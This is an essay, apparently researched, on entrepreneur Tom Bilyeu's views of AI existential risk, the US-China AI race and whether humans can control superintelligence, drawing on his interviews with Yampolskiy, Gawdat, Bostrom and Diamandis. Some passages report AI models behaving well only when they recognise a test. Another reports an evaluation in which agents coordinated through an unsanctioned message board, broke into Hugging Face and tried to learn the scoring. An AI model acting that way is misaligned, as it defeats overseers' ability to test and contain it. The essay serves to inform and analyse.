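# Tom Bilyeu on existential risk and whether humans can control AI

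## Who Tom Bilyeu is and how he came to the subject of AI risk

Tom Bilyeu is an American entrepreneur and interviewer from Tacoma, Washington. He hosts *Impact Theory*, which runs on YouTube and as a podcast. He went to film school, where he made "a terrible senior thesis film", according to Young and Profiting's interview *Tom Bilyeu*, and then moved into business. He, Mike Osborn and Ron Penna sold a company that made software to prevent data leaks, and in 2010 they founded Quest Nutrition, a maker of protein bars. SUCCESS Magazine's short biography *Tom Bilyeu* puts Quest's value at more than $1 billion. Bilyeu left Quest to start Impact Theory, the media company behind the show, and he still heads it. He comes to the subject of AI risk as a business owner who uses AI tools and as an interviewer of people who build or study them, and he has no research background in AI.

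Bilyeu's YouTube channel had well over four million subscribers in October 2026, according to CreatorDB, a site that tracks online video channels. CreatorDB reported that most viewers were American and that the core audience was older male entrepreneurs. The trade site Podnews listed his podcast, Impact Theory, with an average of 4.6 from 10,129 ratings. These figures cover the whole show, and the AI episodes may draw more people or fewer.

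Impact Theory began as a self-improvement show. An older description offered help to anyone "looking to thrive in uncertain times" and credited Bilyeu with improving the lives of over 10,000 people through his online school, Impact Theory University. Past episodes on the podcast's hosting page cover memory training, depression, sex and how to become a high performer. The current description emphasizes news about geopolitics, economics and AI, and "an unbiased pursuit of what's real". But the show continued to address what listeners should do to get ahead, and this shaped how Bilyeu first spoke about AI.

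### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do. A chess program that beats every human player is not AGI, because it can only play chess. "Nearly all" is imprecise, so two informed people can look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI.

Superintelligence goes further, to AI that is far more capable than the best humans in every field. *What if AI just keeps getting smarter*, a video script by Frost and Miotti for the animation channel Rational Animations and the campaign group ControlAI, describes the steps from today's chatbots to systems "vastly smarter than all of humanity combined". Frost and Miotti argue that such systems would pose a significant risk of extinction. ControlAI lobbies governments to act on that risk, so the script is advocacy, but it is fairly representative of the worry that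 guests express on shows like Bilyeu's.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The second case includes futures in which everyone survives, perhaps in comfort, but machines make every decision that matters and people can't regain control. A depression or a decade of mass unemployment could be dreadful without being existential, because societies recover from such things. Bilyeu often moves between existential and recoverable dangers. FOX News Radio's *How AI Could Crash the Economy Within the Next Two Years* (2026), which reran a conversation with him that August, was promoted with the claim that AI could dismantle the economic system within 900 days. That is a forecast of economic collapse, and it would take a further argument to get from there to extinction.

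Control and alignment are easy to confuse. Control is people's ability to direct, correct or switch off an AI system, whatever its aims. Alignment means making the system's aims match what people want. An AI system could have one without the other, just as a prison controls inmates without sharing their aims and a good friend shares your aims without being under your control. It could also be both aligned and under control, or neither.

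Control is enough for a weak system. If a chatbot misbehaves, the operator can shut it down, so its aims, if it has any, hardly matter. A superintelligence would be harder to control because it would be better than its overseers at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to resist being shut down, since it couldn't pursue that goal while off. If control failed, safety would depend entirely on alignment, which the developers would have to get right beforehand.

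Alignment is hard partly because of how developers make AI systems. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares, discusses the idea that AI systems are "grown" rather than "crafted". Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system's outputs score well. Programmers don't write the resulting aims line by line, and those aims may not be what the developers intended.

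A person can think humans will lose control of AI and still expect things to go well because they believe the AI will be friendly, while someone who thinks humans will keep control can still fear the people who will have it. So it helps to ask whether each of Bilyeu's statements is about whether humans will keep control or about whether things will go well.

### Two episodes of 2023

Bilyeu's first episode on AI that year went out on 30 January, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bilyeu (2023), in *Use AI to get ahead while others panic (PREPARE NOW)*, spoke without a guest, to people who feared for their work. The notes that Impact Theory (2023) published with the podcast version give his text in the first person, and it begins: "AI is going to obliterate your job. And that's fantastic news." (At twenty-one minutes Bilyeu probably said a good deal more than the printed text, which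 takes about five minutes to read aloud.)

Bilyeu's sales pitch rests on the argument that the speed at which people think limits how fast they solve problems. Citing Elon Musk, he says that pay follows the difficulty of the problems a person solves. Because AI lifts the limit on thinking, he argues, people who use it can solve harder problems sooner and earn more, at least in "these early days", while most people are still frozen. He says his own company had put AI into its marketing, copywriting, image-making and voice generation within a few months. He tells listeners to stop seeing AI as an enemy, work out how it will disrupt them, and master every tool relevant to their trade.

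This was reasonable career advice for early 2023, but a head start helps only while other people lack it, a weakness that Bilyeu half admits. If every listener took the advice, the advantage would disappear, and they would all be working with AI just to keep up. In the January text, the line "whoever learns the fastest is going to win" refers to individuals and firms. In the solo episodes of 2025, he applies much the same reasoning to countries.

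Extinction does not come up. "See it as a tool," Bilyeu says. "It really is a tool." A tool has no aims of its own, so on this picture there is nothing to align, and control is a matter of practice. When he calls change at this speed "dangerous", he means dangerous to people who aren't paying attention. He does mention *Terminator 2*, a film about a war between humans and machines, but only to make a joke about hype: anyone who expects ChatGPT to turn into liquid metal and save them from space aliens will be disappointed. (In the film the liquid-metal machine is the killer.)

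Bilyeu did not follow his starting premise through to the question of control. If the speed of human thought is the bottleneck, then a machine without that bottleneck will at some point solve problems faster than the people supervising it can follow, which raises the question of whether they can control it. He did hedge his claim about jobs, telling listeners that they would not lose theirs to AI itself, "at least not yet".

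The public argument about AI changed over the next few months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking labs to pause training more powerful systems for six months. At the end of May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

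In June Bilyeu released "Megathreat", a two-part interview with Mo Gawdat, the former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects. Gawdat was also warning about AI on other large shows around the same time. Steven Bartlett opened his *Diary of a CEO* interview with Gawdat, *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, by warning listeners that they might find it upsetting, and called it probably the most important episode he had ever recorded.

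In the January episode Bilyeu made the claims himself, but in June, in "Megathreat", he was interviewing Gawdat, who gave the warning. The contrast between the episodes therefore doesn't show that Bilyeu had changed his mind. He invited Gawdat, questioned him across two episodes and released the result under an alarming name, which is good evidence that he thought his audience should hear the case, but not that he accepted it. He also kept promoting AI tools. In June 2025 he was the guest on Future Tools' *In conversation with Tom Bilyeu, Impact Theory*, where the hosts wanted to know how he used AI in his business and asked about an Instagram post in which he described starting a new company with a five-member AI department. The same conversation was to cover a coming "AI cold war". Since 2023 his work has included both enthusiasm and worry about AI, sometimes in the same episode.

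### How to read a host's views

Bilyeu's solo episodes are the most direct evidence of what he thinks, because he chooses both the subject and the words. Their opening lines still need some caution, since they have to stop people from clicking away. In the January text, he first says that AI will obliterate the listener's job, then a few paragraphs later that the listener will lose it to "a human using AI". These are different predictions, and the second is the better guide to his view at the time because he builds his advice around it. His guest appearances on other people's shows are nearly as direct, since there he is the one giving answers.

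Bilyeu's questions to guests such as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are weaker evidence of his views. A host who asks why people couldn't simply unplug a dangerous machine may believe they could, may think the idea naive and want the guest to explain why, or may be asking for listeners who haven't thought about it before. Hosts also play devil's advocate, and one who pushes back on a pessimist one week may push back on an optimist the next. A sensible reading of Bilyeu's questions is that they show what he thinks needs answering. The case for attributing a view to him is stronger if he states a premise at length before asking, or returns to the same objection with guests who disagree with each other.

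Episode titles are very weak evidence of belief. Impact Theory has used the title *Megathreat* at least twice, including for an episode with Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. Gawdat returned for *AI Is Creating a New God*, and the episode description says he discusses a "short-term dystopia due to human greed". As defined above, a short-term dystopia is not an existential risk, and greed is a fault in the people who control the machines, so the danger described differs from the one the title suggests. The notes to *AGI Is Here*, an episode with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, cover college degrees, jobs and starting a business, and never mention AGI.

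Descriptions also often leave out who said what. The Diamandis notes mention "one concept discussed" and other points that came up without naming who raised them. In its 2026 podcast listing, Impact Theory described an episode in which "Speaker A" explores inequality. Transcription software gives that label to a voice it can't identify, which suggests that nobody checked the text closely before publishing it. Notes like these are a poor basis for telling Bilyeu's opinion from his guest's.

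Bilyeu also uses his show to market products and services. The January 2023 notes offered a free guide to "100x" one's efficiency. The 2026 listing promotes Zero to Founder, a course for people starting a business, and a call for owners who want to grow one. A two-part episode with the technology strategist Salim Ismail, titled in part "Life As We Know It Will Be Gone In 5 Years", has a link labelled "Get AI ready" to a page that Ismail's company, OpenExO, set up for the show's audience.

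AI companies have also advertised on the show. Plaud, which sells AI note-taking products, offered a discount in the notes to the Diamandis episode, and CreatorDB lists it as a current sponsor. Another sponsor, the business-software company NetSuite, has promoted a free guide called *Demystifying AI* in its spot. The other sponsors on those two lists sell things like ketone drinks, clothing, phone service and data privacy. No sponsor on either list develops the frontier models that Bilyeu's guests warn about.

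## Why he thinks the AI race will not stop

In 2025 Bilyeu began discussing how AI would affect the balance of power between countries, as well as his listeners' jobs. On 16 June he released a solo episode on YouTube as *Humans Only Have 2 Years Left... PREPARE NOW* (2025). It had 983,200 views when the American Conservative University podcast reposted it. The podcast version apparently had a milder title, *You Have 2 Years Left Before Everything Gets Rewritten*. The YouTube title sounds like a forecast of extinction, but what Bilyeu said in interviews around that time fits the upheaval suggested by the podcast title much better. He released another solo episode, *AI Has Already Killed*, on 6 October.

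Nine days after the June episode, Wolfe (2025) asked Bilyeu about a recent video, almost certainly that episode. The exchange is in *Building AI Departments, Game Dev, Cold War, and the Mouse Utopia*, the Future Tools interview that also covered his AI department. Bilyeu's answers explain why he thinks nobody can stop the race.

They also explain how he makes these episodes. He scripts each one in full, and a 30-to-50-minute script used to take him about a month. Now he drafts with help from ChatGPT and checks its facts with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because ChatGPT sometimes makes things up. He estimates that AI does "maybe 40%" of the work and says he supplies the taste and the corrections. So the arguments are presumably his own, but a startling opening fact may have come from asking a chatbot for one.

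### Dangers and benefits

The show's description of the October episode starts with autonomous vehicles that have already killed people, then cites experts who warn that unchecked AI could end civilization. These dangers need different arguments. A car that hits a pedestrian has failed at the task its makers gave it, and they can recall it and fix the software. The experts fear a system that is very good at pursuing its aims and that nobody can switch off. Deaths on the road are some evidence that companies deploy AI before it is reliable, but little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence.

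With Wolfe, Bilyeu talked more about social dangers. He expects AI to worsen inequality, inequality to deepen political division, and division to cause violence. He thinks there will be "pockets of violence" within about seven years from people who reject close ties with machines, and he gives the United States about a 50% chance of civil war. His evidence is that only 2% of countries whose debt reached 130% of GDP have avoided revolution or civil war. This can't be right, since Japan, Italy and Greece have all passed that level in this century without either. (He may have been thinking of a count by the investment firm Hirschmann Capital, which found that nearly all such countries had defaulted, in a broad sense that included high inflation.)

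The benefits he describes come mostly from his own business. Creating a character for the video game his company is developing used to take about ten people three months. Now one person can do it in a day if the character has a roughly human shape, though Bilyeu puts the quality at about 80% of what a specialist would produce. He says he hasn't fired anyone to make way for AI, but when someone leaves, he tries to give the work to a colleague who uses AI. Further ahead, he imagines AI driving the cost of energy to zero, after which robots would cost almost nothing and labor would be free, a hope that people in the field call abundance.

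### The race with China

Bilyeu sees AI as part of a wider contest between the US and China. In *Trump's Tariffs, AI Takeover, Bitcoin, 2yrs Left*, a May 2025 interview, he said the two countries were in a cold war "with very high potential for being a kinetic war", meaning one with actual fighting. According to Wolfe, the video described America as having better chips, through Nvidia, and China as having more energy.

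Wolfe asked what would happen if China pulled ahead. Bilyeu answered that China would have the kind of authority the US had in the early 2000s, when, as he sees it, America could tell every other country what to do. If the leading country's AI could crack cryptography, it could break into bank accounts, take over power grids and perhaps interfere with nuclear weapons. He argues that even a 10% chance of this means no government can let a rival get that capability first.

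He concludes that "the odds of it stopping are zero". He argues that lobbying, begging and rioting won't help, because if the US stopped, China would carry on. He thinks that if both governments agreed to stop, the only sensible move would be "for us both to lie and then keep developing it in the background". He compares this to nuclear proliferation.

If a 10% chance of Chinese dominance justifies racing, then a 10% chance of losing control of the AI should also justify not building it, unless losing to China would be worse, and Bilyeu does not compare the two outcomes.

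Bilyeu's account of how the race could end safely also conflicts with his account of how fast AI could improve. He hopes for something like mutually assured destruction, in which both countries have powerful AI and neither dares to use it fully against the other. But shortly afterwards he says that a self-improving AI might make 20,000 years of progress in a single night, so that being a day ahead would mean being 20,000 years ahead. In that case, two countries could stay matched only if they got there on the same night. Nuclear deterrence did not require such close timing, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the US and still caught up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models.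 If Bilyeu is right about the speed of recursive self-improvement, a three-month gap would be far too long for the two countries to stay matched.

In January 2023 Bilyeu told listeners that AI "really is a tool". In June 2025 he raised the question of control by asking whether it would remain one, but he didn't try to answer. He told Wolfe that after a phase of wondering whether he would ever sleep through the night again, he decided that "you really do have to become fatalistic about it". He reasoned that if Elon Musk had tried to warn everybody and nobody had listened, his own chances of success were effectively zero.

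### The "devastating utopia"

Bilyeu also fears what will happen if AI delivers everything its makers promise. In the June episode this is called a "devastating utopia", a world of plenty in which people lose their sense of purpose. When Wolfe called the episode's mouse utopia an analogy, Bilyeu replied, "Man, I wish it was an analogy", and described an experiment from about 1968 in which a scientist gave mice all the food and space they could want. The mice multiplied, then began to attack one another, stopped breeding and died out. Bilyeu thinks this happened because they had nothing to strive for, and he expects the same to apply to people. His other examples are trees that fall over because they grew up without wind, and the children of the rich.

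John Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, did run this experiment. He began with eight mice, and the colony reached about 2,200 before it collapsed. But Calhoun blamed crowding for the collapse. The mice could not leave, and there were many more adults than the colony had social roles for, so the young grew up amid constant interference. Because the mice's lives were both easy and crowded, the experiment can't show that ease caused the collapse. Pensioners often live without needing to work, and they have not generally turned on each other.

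One of Bilyeu's remedies is raising children, though he has none and says he feels odd recommending it. The other is virtual worlds. He thinks that in 50 to 100 years people will be able to enter simulations that seem entirely real and go on quests just hard enough to help them grow. He suspects we hear nothing from aliens because advanced civilizations find it easier to turn inward than to cross space. If humanity retired into simulated quests, it would arguably have given up shaping its future, which comes close to the definition of an existential risk. Bilyeu, who says he went into business so he could tell stories and now develops a game, finds the prospect attractive.

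The whole scenario takes control for granted, since robots will provide free goods only as long as they keep working for people.

### His advice, and Gawdat's different warning

Bilyeu thinks nobody can stop the race, so he tells people to adapt. The October episode offers, according to its description, a "four-part playbook" for protecting yourself and using AI to your advantage. When Wolfe asked how he was preparing, he put understanding the financial system first, then working AI into every part of his job, tracking where the technology is going, and paying attention to politics, which he had ignored until about five years earlier. He uses AI every day, including Christmas, and everyone at Impact Theory has to find some part of their job that AI can make easier. He skips tools that are exciting but slow him down.

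This career advice is more careful than the 2023 version because he now tells people where the tools fail. But it doesn't address the largest danger in the October description, that AI could end civilization, since mastering ChatGPT would make listeners no safer than anyone else if that happened.

Mo Gawdat, a former Google X executive, gave a different warning on Bilyeu's show. Summify's *FINAL WARNING*, a machine-written summary of their interview on the end of the middle class, covers much the same points as Impact Theory's chapter list for *AI Is Creating a New God*, so both probably describe the same conversation. References to tariffs and the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest that they recorded it in early 2025, before both solo episodes.

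Gawdat appears to be the one making the argument about the middle class, which is that in each age wealth goes to whoever owns the crucial resource. That was once the hunter's spear, then the farmer's land, then the factory, and it will soon be the platforms that supply machine intelligence. Their owners will become trillionaires, while almost everyone else will live on a conditional basic income. Gawdat fears poverty and dependence, whereas the problem with Bilyeu's utopia is too much comfort. Gawdat blames human greed for the dystopia he expects, so he urges people to cooperate instead of compete. Summify's summary includes the point that the US and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't identify who made it, so the point can't show where the two men differ. They disagree most clearly about whether humanity will choose differently, which Gawdat thinks is possible and Bilyeu told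 Wolfe will never happen.

### The dilemma with numbers

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. The table uses illustrative numbers, which are not Bilyeu's, to check whether the AI race fits this definition. The middle column gives one country's score if control is never a problem. The last column multiplies that score by *p* whenever at least one country races, where *p* is the chance that humans keep control of what the racers build. Losing control scores zero for everyone.

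| Outcome for one country | Ignoring control | Counting control |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| It races, the other pauses | 4 | 4*p* |
| It pauses, the other races | 1 | *p* |
| Both race | 2 | 2*p* |

Without the control problem, a country always does better by racing. It scores 4 instead of 3 if the other country pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if the other country races. So both countries race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had paused. This is Bilyeu's argument, and it is correct on these numbers.

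Once control is in doubt, racing against a country that pauses scores 4*p*, which beats the 3 for keeping a shared pause only if *p* is above 0.75. If *p* is 0.5, a government that secretly races scores 2, so it does worse than if it had kept its word. But if the other country is racing, racing is still the better choice, because it scores 2*p* and pausing scores only *p*. The countries could therefore also get stuck in a race that neither wants. The outcome depends on trust. With *p* at 0.5, a government does better by pausing if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause too is more than one in three.

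The 0.75 threshold comes from the made-up scores, and Bilyeu could fairly object that permanent dominance is worth far more than 4. If it were worth 10, racing against a country that pauses would be the better choice whenever *p* was above 0.3. Governments will also act on their own estimates of *p*, which may be wrong. A government that puts *p* at 0.9 will cheat, and its rival will then do better by racing as well. Someone who agrees with Roman Yampolskiy that nobody can control a superintelligence would put *p* near zero and see nothing to gain from winning. Bilyeu's claim that there is a "0% chance" of stopping therefore holds only if at least one of the two governments is fairly confident that it can control what it builds.

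### Whether an agreement could hold

Even governments that wanted a pause would need a way to detect cheating. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) discusses tracking chips, limiting the size of training runs, inspections, and a deal between the US and China. The guest, Malo Bourgon, leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence. He agrees with Bilyeu that whoever controlled a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage, but he questions whether it makes sense to talk of controlling one. Nate Soares argued on the Carnegie Endowment's podcast *The World Unpacked* that the US, China and other countries should work together to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

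Verification is possible in principle because training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centers that are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips as they leave the factory and check where they end up.

The history of arms control includes evidence for and against Bilyeu's view. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons program, just as Bilyeu would predict. But that treaty had no inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which did have them, the two superpowers destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The US left that treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Nuclear proliferation, Bilyeu's own comparison, has been more limited than many people expected. In 1963 John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear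 weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do.

But AI may be harder to limit than missiles. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A treaty limit set there would have missed them, and inspectors would have to keep lowering it as methods improve.

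Bilyeu's reply to proposals of this kind is that both sides would lie. He did not discuss with Wolfe whether inspectors could catch them.

Diplomacy in late 2026 mostly supports his pessimism. Al Jazeera (November 2026), in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, reported that António Guterres wanted countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, but no country had to act on his request. The Next Web (November 2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, covered a declaration in which six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The declaration set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the US nor China signed it. Still, the lack of a deal in 2026 doesn't rule one out. Qiushi (November 2026), the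 Communist Party's theory journal, warned in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, which hints that even people close to power in China doubt they can keep control of AI.

### The two-year forecast

The two-year forecast in the June episode ends in June 2027, so it still had six months left in December 2026. "Everything gets rewritten" is too vague to score precisely, and Bilyeu himself has used longer horizons. In the May interview, the host said "twenty four months", and Bilyeu talked about the next five to seven years.

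Work had changed by then, but most of it had not changed fundamentally. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, with AI as a possible cause. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) that a quarter of American businesses used AI.

Bilyeu's fear about cryptography looked more prescient. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released on 5 December 2026, announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, withheld their methods, and saw no immediate threat to the public. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (Bloomingbit, December 2026) reported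 that the findings did not break a standard widely used in online finance, so the bank accounts Bilyeu worried about were safe for the moment. He had imagined a single country making such a discovery, but two competing American companies made it at about the same time.

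## What he asks guests about controlling superintelligence

Bilyeu's argument for racing works only if the winner can control what it builds. On 18 and 19 November 2025, Impact Theory released a two-part interview with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks nobody can control superintelligence. The title of one of his books, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, is a fair outline of his case.

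Yampolskiy came to the subject through poker. His doctoral work was on the safety of online casinos, where bots had just begun to play, and he worried that they would collude and cheat. The bots kept getting better, and the methods for detecting them didn't always keep up. He extended that trend to machines smarter than people and concluded that there would be no safety at all.

### Why Yampolskiy thinks control is impossible

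He has made the argument on many shows. Five months after the Bilyeu episodes, he gave a long version on Triggernometry (2026), a British interview show.

Developers train AI systems instead of writing out the systems' aims, so they have to run experiments to find out what a system can do, much as biologists would study a new species from a remote island. Yampolskiy says that nobody knows how these systems work, and that people don't fully understand the explanations they get.

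People also can't predict what a smarter system will do. A weak chess player facing a strong one can predict the result but not the strong player's moves, because anyone who could predict those moves would play just as well.

He doesn't think testing solves this. Developers retrain or delete models that fail their tests, so only models that pass reach the public. A model can pass because it behaves well, or because it has learned to recognize a test and behave well during it, which Yampolskiy says models already do.

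Nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will follow orders. People might also give up control voluntarily. If a system knows you better than you know yourself, it is tempting to let it make your decisions, and you would no longer be in control even though you may like the results.

The last step is his claim, made on Triggernometry, that "you cannot indefinitely control something smarter than you", even with more money or research. He compares such control to a perpetual motion machine. He says the safety system would have to keep working through every upgrade, hacking attempt and change of owner, and "if it makes one mistake, it could be the last one".

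On another podcast, The Great Simplification (2026), he called for a permanent ban on building superintelligence and said a pause would not be enough. He would keep narrow systems, such as the one that solved protein folding, and build others to cure one disease at a time.

### Does the argument work?

The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that failure is likely. Nobody can guarantee that a flight won't crash, and people still fly. Yampolskiy answers that investigators learn from a crash and make the next plane safer, whereas one failure of a capable enough system would be final. How much this matters depends on how often failures happen and whether they become rarer. The table treats every failure as final and uses illustrative failure rates that are not Yampolskiy's.

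| Chance of losing control | Control lasts 100 years | Control lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9% every year | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% |
| 1% in the first year, halving each year | 98% | 98% |

The first three rows support Yampolskiy. If the yearly risk never falls, control will fail eventually, however small the risk is. But in the last row the risk falls so fast that control will probably last forever. His argument therefore also depends on safety not improving faster than the systems' abilities grow. He does claim this, and told Triggernometry that safety research has got no further than filters and lists of banned topics, which leave the model itself unchanged. That is too dismissive, since developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and Yampolskiy himself says they modify the ones that fail tests.

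The comparison with perpetual motion is also too strong. The laws of physics rule out a perpetual motion machine, and there is no equally firm law about intelligence. The nearest thing in computer science is Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can check how every possible program will behave. Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they designed with a proof in mind. Checking the work of someone much cleverer is also sometimes easy. Simple software can confirm a mathematical proof that its user could never have found. But nobody knows how to state "this system will never harm people" precisely enough to prove it.

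Yampolskiy's confidence about the outcome is harder to defend than his doubts about control. *AI Risk Expert* (2026), a blog post about his interview with the podcaster Jack Neel, reports that he puts the chance of extinction after superintelligence is created at 99.99%. A constant risk would have to be about 9% a year to reach that figure within a century. If nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, it is odd to be that sure it will kill everyone. The chess comparison doesn't help, because we know that a chess player wants to win, whereas we would know only that a superintelligence was likely to get what it wanted.

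Yampolskiy argues that most aims a system could have would harm people as a side effect. For example, a system aiming to run its computers more efficiently might cool the whole planet, freezing everyone. He admits that his examples are "not grounded in anything". They show that a system could kill people without hating them, but they can't support a figure like 99.99%.

His permanent ban is open to a version of his own objection, because it would have to hold forever, under every government, and a single violation could end humanity. The ban might still be the better option, since policing people is surely easier than policing something smarter than people, but it isn't guaranteed to work either.

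In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The nonprofit evaluator METR investigated the attack and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 took part in the break-in. By METR's account, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, which fits Yampolskiy's point that developers select systems for passing tests. Containment can therefore fail well before superintelligence. This failure was not final, since METR could investigate it afterwards, but it's doubtful that anyone could do the same with a system far more capable than people.

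### What Bilyeu already accepted

Bilyeu's interview with Wolfe is the better guide to what he accepts, because there he was answering the questions. It took place almost five months before the Yampolskiy episodes, so it can't show whether Yampolskiy persuaded him of anything. He had already granted an important premise of Yampolskiy's argument when he told Wolfe that AI might make 20,000 years of progress in a night, since nobody would be able to predict or check such an AI by morning. He had also ruled out Yampolskiy's remedy, because he thinks the race can't be stopped. Someone who holds both views and accepts the rest of the argument should expect a catastrophe. Bilyeu gave Wolfe a probability for civil war but none for losing control of AI.

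Bilyeu and Yampolskiy distrust AI for different reasons. Bilyeu told Wolfe that he doesn't let AI agents work on their own because "I don't trust it to that level right now". He had found that the tools got confused when he gave them too much to do, so he split the work into small tasks and corrected the results himself. By that reasoning, a more capable system deserves more trust, but Yampolskiy would trust it less because it would be better at hiding what it was doing. Bilyeu's way of working also shows how people might hand over control to AI even if it never rebels. He checks the results because the tools still make mistakes, so he has less reason to check them as the tools improve.

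Bilyeu also told Wolfe that he sees "a transhumanist future", in which people use technology to change their bodies and minds. Several years earlier, he and the DJ Steve Aoki had written a comic book, *Neon Future*, about a society that splits between people who get implants and people who turn against them. The danger in that story comes from other humans. Some people who hope to merge with AI think it would solve the control problem, because nobody needs to control a part of themselves. But if the artificial part did nearly all the thinking, the biological part would be like Yampolskiy's weak chess player.

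Bilyeu gave Elon Musk's failed warnings as a reason for fatalism. Musk once compared building superintelligence to summoning a demon, and he now runs a company that is trying to build it. Blurred Culture's *Summoning a Demon* describes Yampolskiy discussing this contradiction with another host, Patrick Bet-David. On Triggernometry, Yampolskiy suggested that the people building AI want money and power. If they think someone will create it whatever they do, they may hope to gain from being the one who "created God". This is close to Bilyeu's own reasoning about countries.

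Bilyeu told Wolfe that Grok, Musk's chatbot, made him feel Musk was trying to keep a promise to build a "maximum truth seeking machine", which he found encouraging. Musk has argued that such an AI would be safe because it would find humans interesting. But a system could have perfectly accurate beliefs about people and still not care what happened to them.

### Nick Bostrom on purpose and digital minds

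The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make the control problem widely known. Impact Theory rebroadcast Bilyeu's interview with him, *Life Will Get Weird The Next 3 Years*, as a fan favorite on 2 May 2026. The original probably dates from August 2024, since several sponsor codes in the episode contain "August24". The rebroadcast kept the title, so "the next 3 years" now reads as starting in 2026.

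The description, which Impact Theory wrote in Bilyeu's voice, mentions alignment and the "catastrophic consequences of powerful AI systems", but gives more space to how people would live with AI that works. It promotes Bostrom's newer book, *Deep Utopia*, about finding meaning once technology has solved most practical problems. Bilyeu's "devastating utopia" is about the same problem. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy lists the loss of meaning alongside extinction and mass suffering. He calls it "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living.

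The description also lists the automation of the police and the military, beside the centralization of power, which complicates the idea that more control is always better. Machines under perfect control would obey an order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers can refuse, so solving the control problem could make a dictator more secure. Yampolskiy told Triggernometry that people can at least look forward to a human dictator's death, whereas an AI dictator would be immortal.

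The description also raises the question of whether AI deserves moral consideration. If it does, then switching a system off or erasing its memory, which are basic methods of control, could wrong the system. Bilyeu told Wolfe that he gives ChatGPT a document of shared memories and instructions to simulate consciousness, and that it chose its own name. When a glitch once erased about eight hours of conversation, he was upset enough to joke that it had scarred him. But he said he was "well aware the AI isn't like that", so he seems to treat the relationship as a useful pretense.

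### Peter Diamandis and the optimists

Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE Foundation, is one of Bilyeu's most optimistic guests, but the chapter list for their April 2024 interview, *Life Will Get Weird The Next 5 Years!* (2024), includes about 50 minutes on "The dangers of AI". The dangers in the description are mostly social, such as political polarization, misinformation and AI that exploits people's biases. Diamandis says there is "no on off switch", but he is talking about technological progress, which he and Bilyeu both believe nobody can halt, rather than about switching off a particular AI system.

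They spoke again for the 2026 episode *AGI Is Here*. Impact Theory's notes mention possible unrest among young people who can't find their place, and describe abundance as depending on people changing their attitudes and schools changing what they teach. The notes don't mention loss of control or extinction. Summify's machine-written summary, *AGI Is Here — And Society Isn’t Ready*, mentions "runaway automation" and misuse by despots and terrorists, and includes two ideas for keeping AI friendly.

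One idea is that AI could care for people as a mother cares for her child. Summify attributes this to a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, almost certainly Geoffrey Hinton. Such an AI would be aligned with people without being under their control. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, used the same example on Clearer Thinking, saying that parents try hard to keep their children safe but are not under their children's control. The comparison describes a good outcome without explaining how to reach it. Evolution gave mothers their instincts over millions of years, and developers would have to produce something similar through training.

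The other idea is to code ethics directly into an AI system's objectives. Konstantin Kisin, one of Triggernometry's hosts, asked Yampolskiy about a very similar idea, and Yampolskiy replied, "We don't write any code," meaning that developers can't simply insert a rule. Bilyeu had interviewed Yampolskiy months earlier, so he was well placed to raise this objection with Diamandis, but Summify's account doesn't include it.

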